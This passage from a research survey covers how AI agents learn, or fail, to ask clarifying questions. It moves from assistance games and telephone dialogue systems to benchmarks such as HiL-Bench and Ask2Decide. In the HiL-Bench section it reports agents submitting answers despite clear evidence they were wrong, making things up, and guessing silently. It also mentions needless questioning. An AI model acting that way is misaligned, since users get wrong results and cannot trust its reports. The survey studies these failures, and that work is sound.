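**The human answers sensibly and honestly.** Random errors make a question less valuable, as they did in the off-switch game, and deliberate errors can make the answer misleading. A single user shares a reward with the agent, so the user gains nothing by lying. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider a robot serving several people who want different things in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. They adapt a theorem from voting theory to show that when people care mainly about what the robot does later, any deterministic rule that prevents strategic behavior must either allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. If the heads of sales and finance share an agent,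 for example, each may overstate what they need.

Fickinger and colleagues found that people have less incentive to mislead when they express preferences through actions that affect their own reward, because a misleading action then reduces that reward. Someone who types a false answer to a question gives up almost no reward, so clarifying questions lack this protection.

### Whether training finds the policy that asks

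The results so far describe the policy that earns the most reward if the assumptions hold, but they don't establish that training will find it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues approximate that policy at run time, whereas a learned policy has to come from the attempts the model makes in training. If the model never asks, or asks and then ignores the answer, asking earns no extra reward and training doesn't reinforce it. Two policies can also score the same in training and behave differently afterward, for example if one tracks what the user could want and the other asks whenever a request contains the word "quarter".

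In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) showed that something like asking can emerge from a shared reward. They trained two neural networks together in small grid worlds. Only the "principal" was given the kind of object to collect, so the "assistant" had to infer it. Both received +1 for each right object and −1 for each wrong one. They could communicate only by moving.

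In one experiment, a principal and an assistant moved through a small L-shaped corridor containing one object, and each could see only one cell away. Each move by the principal incurred a penalty of 0.1. In half the tasks the assistant also knew the target, so the principal couldn't tell whether the assistant needed help. The assistant learned to step into the principal's view when it didn't know the target. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step toward the object only if the assistant should collect it.

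Nobody rewarded the assistant for asking, so this is close to strict end-to-end learning, although the researchers chose the penalty for the principal's moves. But the corridor allowed only eight different tasks, and the researchers tested the networks on the same eight they had used in training. Training took 15 million episodes, in 150,000 updates of 100 episodes each.

The human test used a different game, collecting lemons or plums on a 5 × 5 grid. Ten people each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 alone. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 without it, while assistants playing with their original training partners averaged 4.6. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant pursued the wrong fruit for the whole game. Excluding those games, the human-assistant teams averaged 4.7, so the shortfall came from assistants misreading people who didn't move like their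 training partners. The corridor "question" was never tested with people. Training on the fruit game was also unstable, with 75% of runs failing under the original method and 64% under the improved one.

Laidlaw and colleagues studied a far larger problem, a version of Minecraft in which an assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint the assistant can't see. The grid measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are about 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The reward is +1 for correctly placing or breaking a block and −1 for doing so incorrectly.

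Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm of which GRPO is a variant. With a simulated human, the assistant built 0.0% of the house. Changes to the network, the reward and the training objective raised that to 7.2%. They think the reward was too noisy, since it depended partly on the human's moves, and even a sensible guess about the house often lost a point. Early in training, the assistant learned most clearly that placing blocks loses points, so it did almost nothing. A language agent whose first questions are clumsy might similarly learn not to ask.

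The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. One network estimates which block belongs in each position, what the human will do next, which actions look promising, and how much reward will follow. A search program uses these estimates to simulate sequences of moves, and the network learns to choose the actions that the search favors. With the same simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house, and the human needed 158 actions instead of 200. The assistant did just as well with the search turned off after training, so the network had learned what the search found.

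This evidence does not clearly support end-to-end learning in the strict sense. PPO was a purer test because it had to learn everything from reward, and it mostly failed. AssistanceZero also trained its predictions directly on the true blueprints, which it could see after each training episode but not while playing.

Laidlaw and colleagues needed a better simulated human for the final assistant, because simulated humans that simply maximized reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. So they recorded five people in 18 building sessions and combined imitation of those recordings with planning. In a study, real players rated the resulting assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. Players also needed significantly fewer building actions with the resulting assistant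 than when they worked alone.

The assistant could move, place or break blocks, or do nothing, but it couldn't ask questions. It learned to infer goals from what people did, including their corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with messages as actions, another model playing the user, and a judge with access to the real task. They expect this to encourage clarifying questions, but they didn't test it.

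Lazarski and Fisac (2026) identify a class of assistance games in which one round of reasoning about the other player is enough to find an exact solution. In these games, every goal has its own signal, and the human loses nothing by giving it. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. The block-building game belongs to this class, but many requests to a language agent probably don't, since a short message can fit several goals equally well.

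*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for repeated assistance games. In each round, the human sees a new preference and acts, the assistant responds to that action, and both see the reward. The assistant runs a separate learner for each action the human might take, and so gradually learns how to respond to each. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Halving the remaining shortfall from that 63% level takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree on a code beforehand. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

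That guarantee is weak for the quarterly report. If perfect communication earns 10 per report, 63% is 6.3, which is less than the 7 the agent gets by always writing the calendar version. The algorithms may do better than their worst case, but the theorem doesn't rule out an assistant that ignores the manager. The theorem also assumes that the assistant sees the true reward after every round and that preferences don't depend on earlier rounds. Each round allows only one action by the human and one response by the assistant, so the assistant never gets to ask anything. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long interaction about a single fixed preference, which is what an agent faces when it tries to clarify a request.

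## Learned questioning in dialogue systems and search

Researchers were training machines to decide what to ask people long before language models became common. They started with telephone systems that helped callers find a train, a restaurant or something to do. Later, researchers working on web search looked for the question that would most help someone who had typed a vague query.

### The dialogue manager

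In a telephone system, a speech recognizer turns the caller's words into text and a dialogue manager decides what to do next. The manager keeps a record of the conversation, called the state. Much of the state is a list of slots for the details the system needs before it can answer. A phone line for ordering sales reports might have slots for the region, the period and the type of quarter. If a caller says "Europe, last quarter", the first two slots fill and the third stays empty.

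At each turn, the manager picks from a short list of actions, such as asking for a slot, confirming a value or giving an answer. Weisz, Budzianowski and colleagues (2018), in *Sample efficient deep reinforcement learning for dialogue systems with large action spaces*, recall that developers traditionally planned these choices by hand, using flowcharts. Reinforcement learning replaces the flowchart with a reward. A common one, which Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) use in *Learning from Real Users*, is

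*R* = 20 × success − *N*

Here success is 1 or 0, and *N* is the number of exchanges between the system and the user. An extra question lowers the reward by 1, so it is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. The designers don't have to write a rule about when to ask, but they must choose the 20-point reward for success and the 1-point penalty per exchange.

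### NJFun

Around 2000, researchers at AT&T built NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey. It had slots for the activity, the town and the time of day. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes how the system learned from calls with real people.

NJFun learned how much initiative to leave to the caller. "How may I help you?" lets callers give all three details at once, but their replies are harder to recognize than replies to "Please say an activity name." NJFun also learned when to confirm a value and when to move on. When one caller asked for a historic site, the recognizer's output included the word "zoo", and NJFun asked, "Did you say you are interested in going to a zoo?"

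Singh and colleagues reduced each conversation to seven features, including the current slot, the recognizer's confidence and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. This gave 62 possible states. NJFun could choose between two actions in 42 of them, so there were 2^42 possible policies, or about 4.4 trillion.

For training, 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls to carry out set tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. NJFun chose at random whenever it had a choice. The reward was +1 if it ended up searching for exactly the right activity, town and time, and −1 otherwise. From the logs, the researchers estimated *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. They then computed the value of each action:

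*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ_s′ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) max_a′ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

The value of confirming the town, for example, is the average value of the states that confirming leads to, assuming the system makes the best choices from then on. The learned policy takes the action with the highest value in each state.

That policy opened with "How may I help you?" and became more directive if it had to ask again. It mainly confirmed answers when the recognizer's confidence was low, but the cutoff differed between slots and depended on how the call had gone. It didn't confirm every answer even though extra turns had no penalty, possibly because the recognizer could also mishear a "yes" or "no", and because 311 calls gave only rough estimates of each action's value.

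In the test, 21 other employees made 124 calls with the learned policy. The share of calls that ended in exactly the right search rose from 52% to 64%, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). A measure that gave partial credit for an incomplete but correct search improved significantly. Callers' ratings of the system didn't change significantly.

The gains came after people had some practice with NJFun. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on each person's last four tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, a drop that could be chance. Most of the training calls came from people with some practice, so the policy may have learned to suit them.

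The 52% is also a weak baseline, since it comes from random choices. For a better comparison, Singh and colleagues picked out the training calls that happened to follow one of five standard hand-written policies. The best of these policies always asked open questions and always confirmed. It averaged a reward of 0.27 over 11 calls, compared with 0.67 over the 12 calls that matched the learned policy, but the difference was not significant. The comparison also favors the learned policy, because the researchers computed that policy from the same calls. With new callers, the learned policy also averaged 0.27. NJFun learned a sensible policy from a few hundred conversations, but the experiment doesn't establish that this policy was better than a simple rule.

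NJFun came close to strict end-to-end learning because its reward depended only on the outcome. But its designers had already narrowed every decision to two reasonable options.

### Confirming when the goal is uncertain

NJFun stored the recognizer's best guess with a rough confidence level. A POMDP dialogue manager instead keeps a probability for each thing the user might want and updates these probabilities after every reply. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) explains that this makes a system more robust to speech recognition errors.

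*Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (Lison, 2013) applied this approach to a small humanoid robot that moves around and picks up objects on request. The robot receives a reward of +6 for carrying out the right action and −6 for the wrong one. It loses 0.5 for asking the user to confirm a correct guess, 1.5 for asking the user to confirm a wrong one, and 1 for asking the user to repeat the request.

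These numbers determine when the robot should ask. Suppose it gives probability *p* to its best guess, always understands the next reply, and gets no second chance after a wrong action. If the user rejects its guess, it asks them to repeat the request. The expected rewards are:

- Act now: 6*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 6
- Confirm first: 5.5*p* + 3.5(1 − *p*) = 3.5 + 2*p*
- Ask the user to repeat: 6 − 1 = 5

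The robot should ask for a repeat when *p* is below 75%, confirm when it is between 75% and 95%, and act without asking above 95%. If a wrong action had a reward of −20, the robot should confirm until *p* reached about 98%. These thresholds follow from the numbers Lison wrote, so nobody had to write them directly.

Lison's robot learned how users behave, while the rewards stayed fixed. One version had to estimate 228 parameters. Another used six hand-written rules, such as one for how a user responds when the robot tries to confirm the wrong request, and had to estimate only 14. The version with rules learned faster in simulation, so some hand-written knowledge can make learning easier.

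### Who decides whether a conversation succeeded

NJFun's designers knew what each caller was supposed to want because they had assigned the tasks. The operators of a public service don't have this information. They could ask callers whether they got what they needed, but Su and colleagues report that such ratings are noisy and had led to slow learning and poor policies.

In the researchers' experience, even paid users deviate from their assigned tasks at least 20% of the time, so a system can give them everything they ask for and still fail the check against the assigned task. Researchers usually kept only the conversations where the user's rating agreed with the check, which meant collecting about 850 conversations to get 500 usable ones.

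Su and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict success from the conversation alone. The network learned from simulated users, whose goals the researchers knew. Its predictions then served as the reward for training a restaurant dialogue system on 500 conversations with paid workers. In a later test, workers judged 89.5% of this system's conversations successful, compared with 84.9% for one trained with the usual remedy. The difference is small relative to the uncertainty, but the new method didn't require knowing the workers' tasks or discarding any conversations.

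The network learned to detect whether the system provided what the user asked for, and the simulated users stated everything they wanted. If a manager never mentions fiscal quarters, the network could rate a conversation that ends with the calendar report as a success. Training on that reward would do little to teach a system to ask about the quarters.

### What the systems learned and what people wrote

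Designers chose almost everything around the learned policy. The table compares NJFun with the main version of the restaurant guide that Weisz and colleagues trained.

| Part | NJFun | Restaurant guide |
|---|---|---|
| Slots | Activity, town, time of day | Attributes in the restaurant database |
| State | Seven features | 268 numbers representing beliefs about the conversation |
| Actions | Two options at each choice | 15 general actions, with rules to fill in the details |
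| Limits | Fixed order of slots, each requested at most twice | A filter that blocks unsuitable actions |
| Reward | +1 or −1 for the final search | 20 for success, minus 1 per turn |
| Users in training | Employees with set tasks | A simulator with random goals |
| Learned from reward | Which option to take in each of 42 states | Which action to take given the current beliefs |

Weisz and colleagues tested how much of this they could remove. The filter stops the system from recommending a restaurant before it knows anything about what the user wants. Without it, their algorithm learned more slowly and ended up slightly worse. Learning also slowed when they replaced the 15 general actions with 1,035 specific ones, so that the policy had to learn some of what the rules had done. The added actions differed only in which facts the system mentioned when it gave information, so they gave it no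 new questions to ask.

### Why companies kept their flowcharts

Paek's *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2006) already weighed the method's strengths and weaknesses for practical deployment. The most direct account of why companies held back is *From research to industry*, by the French telecoms company Orange. Reinforcement learning had been able to halve the number of failed dialogues, but developers still preferred simpler systems because they valued robustness, readable code and easy maintenance over performance. The learning algorithms also needed a lot of computing power.

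This is one company's account, but it suggests that poor performance wasn't the main obstacle. A table of learned values is harder to correct than a flowchart, which a developer can read to find and change the branch that asks a bad question.

Orange also tried a compromise, described in *Enhanced Monitoring Tools and Online Dialogue Optimisation Merged into a New Spoken Dialogue System Design Experience*. Developers use a graphical tool to draw several versions of part of a conversation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm helps them compare the results. As with NJFun, people write the options and learning helps choose between them, but the developers can also see the results and change the options.

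### Choosing questions for people who need help

Slots work well for booking a restaurant, but nobody can list in advance every detail that might matter in a request for technical help. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) therefore used questions people had already asked. They collected 77,097 examples from three StackExchange forums about computers. Each example contains a post, a clarifying question from another user and the original poster's answer.

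For each post, their system finds the ten most similar posts in the data, including the post itself, and takes the questions attached to them as candidates. It then ranks each question *q* for post *p* by

Σ_a *P*(*a* | *p*, *q*) *U*(*p* + *a*)

Here *P* is the estimated probability of answer *a*, and *U* is how useful the post would be with that answer added. Rao and Daumé call this the expected value of perfect information. It leaves out the post's current value, which is the same for every question and so doesn't affect the ranking.

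However, the system learned *U* from labels that were 1 for the question and answer that really went with a post and 0 for the nine others. The labels didn't record whether anyone solved the problem, so the system learned something closer to what a forum user would ask than what would help fix the computer.

Rao and Daumé had ten experts judge the candidate questions for 500 posts, with two experts per post. In 27.7% of cases, the first choice of their decision-theoretic system was a question that at least one expert had called the best. The figure was 25.2% for an ordinary neural network with the same inputs and 17.5% for random choice. When Rao and Daumé removed the original question that had appeared under each post, the differences between the neural networks were no longer statistically significant, so the decision-theoretic formula helped mainly when the original question was among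 the candidates.

The experts rarely agreed on the best question, but they agreed much more often on which questions were acceptable. Training a model to reproduce one "correct" question may therefore penalize it for asking another that is just as good.

### Clarifying questions in web search

*Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues, 2019) measured whether asking a question improves search results. Its dataset, Qulac, has 198 vague or ambiguous queries and 762 specific needs behind them. Someone who types "dinosaur" might want books or pictures. Paid workers wrote most of the 2,639 questions and answered them as people with each need would, producing 10,277 question-answer pairs. To score a question, the researchers added it and its answer to the query and searched again.

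Asking one good question can greatly improve search results. The top result was relevant 19.3% of the time with the original query alone and 49.9% of the time with the best available question. The second figure is an upper limit, because the researchers picked each question after seeing how much its answer improved the results.

A trained model's questions achieved less than half of the possible improvement in search results. In the main comparison, which included conversations with several questions, the top result was relevant 18.4% of the time without a question, 26.6% with the model's questions and 38.2% with the best questions. A simple formula for predicting search quality, which was not trained on questions, reached 25.5%. The worst questions lowered the figure to 14.5%.

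Some failures had little to do with the question. As the theory predicts, even a good answer helps little if the system can't use it. For the query "dog heat", the model asked whether the user wanted to know how to care for a dog in hot weather. The worker replied, "No, I want to know what happens when a dog is too hot." The answer was clear, but the results got much worse, perhaps because the useful pages didn't contain the same words.

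Qulac fixes the number of questions, so it can't test whether a system can decide when to ask. The ClariQ competition, described in *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020), added that decision. Entrants had to rate how much each request needed clarification, from 1 to 4, and choose a question for requests that needed it. In the second stage, systems talked with people and had to balance asking too many questions against giving irrelevant answers.

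Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions*, tested several language models of the time on an expanded version of the data, with 298 topics. Human annotators largely agreed about which requests needed clarification. They rated "What is average charitable donation?" 1 and "I'm looking for information on worm" 4, with higher ratings meaning a greater need for clarification. The best model predicted these ratings with an F1 score of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect.

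Choosing a question for an unfamiliar topic was harder still. On the test topics, the top result was relevant 22.7% of the time with no question and 42.8% with the best question. Six automatic methods for choosing a question scored between 21.2% and 24.5%, so some did worse than asking nothing. One model, ELECTRA, had scored 30.0% during development, compared with 20.6% for no question. The development set had fewer topics, and a test on only a few topics can make a system seem better at asking than it is.

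### How people react to being asked

There is less evidence about whether users mind being asked. Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Johannes Kiesel and colleagues, which found that voice search users like being prompted for clarification. Singh and colleagues mention that some callers enjoy frequent confirmation, even when unnecessary, because it reassures them that the system understands.

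Qulac can't show whether a series of poor questions would make users lose patience or give up on the search, because its workers were paid to answer and saw one question at a time. NJFun's callers could get impatient, and they didn't rate the system higher when it completed more tasks, so a system can get better at finding out what people want without making them noticeably happier with the conversation.

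### What language models changed

A language model can read the whole conversation instead of seven features and write questions that no developer anticipated, so it doesn't need slots or a short list of actions. Mo, Mao and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey of Conversational Search* that language models are blurring the boundaries between the once-separate parts of a search system, but they still count recognizing when clarification is needed among the main challenges.

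Developers still have to define success and decide whether to penalize questions, and training at scale still requires simulated users. Language models can make simulated users more flexible, but the simulations may still behave differently from a real user, such as a busy manager.

The old frame also helped the system detect missing information. In the phone line for sales reports, an empty slot shows that the type of quarter is missing, whereas a language model has to recognize for itself that "last quarter" could mean two things. NJFun's designers also made sure that it tried both openings. It began 156 training calls with "How may I help you?" and 155 with a request for an activity, so it had plenty of evidence about each. A language model that almost always starts work immediately may finish thousands of training tasks without once asking the question that would have helped.

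## Why agents guess instead of asking

Most of the tasks that developers use to train and test agents come with complete instructions. An agent that asks about such a task learns nothing it needs, so asking is a mistake if it has even a small downside.

Suppose developers train the reporting agent on requests that all state the dates, in a setting where nobody answers questions. In three of four attempts, the agent writes the report immediately and scores 1. In the fourth, it asks which quarters the manager means, waits for a reply, runs out of time and scores 0. The average score is 0.75, so GRPO gives each of the three attempts an advantage of +0.25 and the fourth an advantage of −0.75.

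Trinh and colleagues point out that when only the finished work is scored, an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement gets the same score as one that asked. But an agent won't guess correctly every time, so over many tasks an outcome reward would still favor asking if the tasks had real gaps and someone to answer questions. The usual coding benchmarks have no real gaps and no one to answer questions.

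If this explanation is right, giving agents a reason to ask should make them guess less, but it shouldn't help much if guessing reflects a limit on what training can do.

### What training on complete problems does

Tong, Zhang and colleagues tested part of this explanation in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train small language models on complete reasoning problems, rewarding only correct final answers. They then gave the models 274 problems that each lacked a fact needed for a unique answer. A response scored highest if it asked for the missing fact and lowest if it made one up without saying so. Responses that gave a formula with the unknown left in, or declined to answer, scored in between.

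| Model | Before this training | Trained on complete problems | Trained with about 30% incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8 | 8.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.2 | 5.3 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 6.2 | 53.6 |

Training on complete problems made the two Qwen models much better at mathematics but much worse at handling missing facts. The smaller Qwen model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 37.1% to 64.6%. The Llama model is an exception to this decline in handling missing facts, but its score was so low at the start that it could not fall much.

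Mixing incomplete problems into the training reversed the damage with little loss in the competition score, which was still 64.2% for the smaller Qwen model. A larger share of incomplete problems lowered the score more. In shorter training runs, it was 63.3% when a tenth of the problems were incomplete and 52.6% when half were.

The gains probably look larger than they are, because Tong and colleagues used the same response categories to reward the models in training and to test them. The models also never received answers to their questions, so the experiment can't show whether they would have used the answers well.

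### Telling an agent to ask

A developer can also give an agent a reason to ask by changing its prompt. In *AMBIG-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model remove much of the detail from 500 software bug reports. A simulated user with the full report could answer the coding agents' questions. The agents almost never asked without instructions to do so. When the prompt required them to ask, they fixed up to 74% more bugs than without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

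To test whether agents can judge when a question is necessary, the researchers mixed full and shortened reports and made asking optional. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the shortened reports. When told that asking was critical to success, it missed 18% of them and asked about only 3% of the full reports. With the same prompt, Llama asked about 93% of the full reports and did no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart.

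Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of these optional prompts, although it was about as good at coding as Sonnet 4. Learning to write good code evidently doesn't teach a model to ask. But the test counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would have missed questions from an agent that explored the code for longer before asking.

The models also differed in what they asked. When the prompt required questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked an average of 6.0 per bug and Sonnet 4 asked 4.0, but both got about the same amount of new information. Sonnet 4 searched the code first and asked about what it couldn't find there. Qwen asked immediately, including about details it could have looked up. When the user told Qwen which files to change, it often searched for them anyway.

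Those models date from 2024 and 2025. By February 2026, newer models asked more readily, but not in every kind of work. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, deleted details from tasks in three agent benchmarks, then ran agents on the altered tasks to see which deletions mattered. They counted a task as passed if the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

In one benchmark, where agents work with outside tools and databases, Claude Opus 4.5 passed every original task but only 47% of the altered ones. When it could ask questions, it passed 78% of the altered tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its attempts on this benchmark but in only 11% on software tasks, where the option to ask didn't raise its pass rate of 79%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its software attempts, and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91%. Pu and colleagues used a language model to review the questions,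 and it flagged needless clarification in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included a question.

A sentence in the prompt about the user's time had a large effect on how often Sonnet 4.5 asked questions. The model asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when told that the user was waiting to answer, but 124 when told that the user was very busy and shouldn't be disturbed over minor details. The gain in partial credit from asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points, so some of the questions it dropped would have helped. Still, the model could adjust how often it asked when given a reason to.

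### Gaps that appear during the work

These experiments removed details from the initial request. HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues released in April 2026, also has gaps in the code and data, so many of the gaps appear only after the agent has started. It has 300 tasks, half software changes and half SQL database queries. Each task contains three to five gaps, for a total of 1,131.

Missing facts account for about 42% of the gaps. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of how short a quick stop is. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for countries in the Middle East. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

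The annotators rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. The researchers accepted a task only if their reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given all the missing information. Guessing therefore adds almost nothing to an agent's score, unlike on ordinary benchmarks.

HiL-Bench also scores the questions. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that address a planted gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. The combined score is

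Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them with 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but only four of its questions were useful, so its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, its precision, recall and Ask-F1 would all be 80%.

The April results were poor for every model. Passing again means succeeding in at least one of three attempts.

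| Task | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| SQL | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
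| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The pass rates understate how well the models asked, because a model fails the whole task if it misses a single gap. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2% of the gaps in SQL tasks. If it had a 61.2% chance of resolving each of four gaps independently, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to its actual pass rate of 39.3%.

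No model resolved half the gaps in software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know enough about common engineering practice to always have a plausible default, whereas an undefined business term in a database is easier to recognize as a gap. If so, the sales report would be a hard case, because calendar quarters are an obvious default.

An agent can also notice a problem and still not ask. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 sort more than 3,600 failures by cause. On SQL tasks where it could ask for help, Opus 4.6 had 20 failures classed as pursuing the wrong goal or making something up. In 8 of them, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. The GPT models more often acted on a false belief without appearing to notice that they were missing information. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a database column that didn't exist, according to the task's documentation.

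### Training a model on HiL-Bench

To see whether training could improve this judgment, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the open model Qwen3 32B. They trained one version on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and kept 30 tasks of each kind for testing.

The model earned 0.3 for each question that matched a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also earned the share of gaps it had found, from 0 to 1, but nothing for passing the task. If it found all four gaps and asked one irrelevant question, its total reward was 4 × 0.3 − 0.1 + 1 = 2.1.

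This reward encourages the model to ask a lot of questions. In a task with four gaps, finding another one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 to the reward, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. The model could ask five useless questions for every useful one and still increase its reward, but a busy manager might not want to answer that many.

Both precision and recall improved on the test tasks. The pass rate also rose, although the reward didn't depend on it, so the better questions seem to have helped with the work. Training on SQL tasks also led to better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller.

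Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve by itself. But it may have learned something simpler, that there is always something to ask about. This could have improved its results on both kinds of task, because every task in training and testing had at least three gaps and the same kind of simulated user. Testing the model on tasks with no gaps as well, as the bug-report experiment did, would help distinguish the two explanations.

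The experiment supports end-to-end learning only in the loose sense, because the reward scored the questions themselves. It does show that a fairly small amount of training can change a model's tendency to guess.

### Scores in December 2026

Commercial models have improved a great deal since April. On 5 December 2026, the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page had these scores, which appear to be pass rates for SQL and software tasks combined:

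| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (medium reasoning effort) | 77.33 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.32 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium reasoning effort) | 62.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.33 |

Opus 4.6 had a combined pass rate of 24% in the original paper, so the newer scores aren't directly comparable with the older ones. In the current ranking, though, the best models score about twice as high as Opus 4.6.

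Since the gaps are so hard to guess, the leading models must be asking many of the right questions. They may also be asking many useless ones, which the pass rate doesn't penalize. The prompt tells agents that a knowledgeable person is available and to ask when they can't resolve something, so the scores don't show how often these models would ask without being told to.

It's unclear from the ranking why scores improved. General progress in AI probably isn't the full explanation, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.33, no better than Opus 4.6. Developers may have trained newer models on similar tasks, or on the 200 public HiL-Bench tasks. That would make the scores a less reliable guide to how models handle unfamiliar work, but would also be further evidence that training can teach models to ask.

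### Choosing facts that matter

Every planted gap in HiL-Bench matters, but a real user also knows many things that wouldn't change the agent's work. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that includes both kinds of fact. It was released in November 2026 and has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling nurses. A simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. Some would change the best plan, while others, called twins, sound just as important but wouldn't.

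Tang and colleagues price each hidden fact by the regret of not knowing it. A plan's loss ℓ is 0 if it is the best possible plan and 1 if nobody could carry it out. Let θ be the planning problem without fact *h*, and θ_h the same problem with it. The regret is

Δ_h = min_x max{ ℓ(*x*; θ), ℓ(*x*; θ_h) }

The worst-case loss of each plan *x* is the larger of its losses with and without the fact. The regret is the smallest worst-case loss among all plans. It is 0 if the same plan is best either way.

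In one task, an agent schedules rides for two vehicles. Its records list vehicle 1 as available until 11:40, but the vehicle must be back by 10:00. An agent that has only the records incurs a regret of 0.353 from not knowing this. Not knowing about an earlier return time for vehicle 2 adds no regret, because that time doesn't affect the best plan.

The regret also depends on what else the agent knows. Once the agent knows all the other facts, the regret for vehicle 1's return time falls to 0.007, while the regret for a 25-minute limit on each ride rises from 0 to 0.141. An agent that judges each question separately could therefore dismiss the ride limit too early.

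Regret, unlike the value of information, ignores how likely each possibility is. If the wrong sales report is useless, the regret from not knowing which quarters the manager means is 1, whether the agent is 70% or 98% sure of its guess. The agent can use regret to identify which facts could matter, but it still needs probabilities to decide whether a question is worth the interruption.

Four models from late 2026 made good plans when they had all the facts and poor ones when they had to ask. The losses below are for the first plan each model submitted, before any feedback. The last two columns give the share of each kind of fact that the model asked about.

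| Model | Loss with all facts | Loss when it had to ask | Questions per task | Facts that matter | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.03 | 0.60 | 8.2 | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.06 | 0.80 | 3.9 | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.26 | 0.82 | 5.9 | 36% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 2% | 0% |

GLM-5.3 Flash mostly guessed. The other three models asked many questions but were only slightly more likely to ask about facts that mattered than about twins. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but asked about only 24% of the facts that mattered, compared with 21% of the twins. It scored 62.33 in the December HiL-Bench ranking, so a model can do fairly well when every gap matters but struggle to pick out the important gaps when only some matter.

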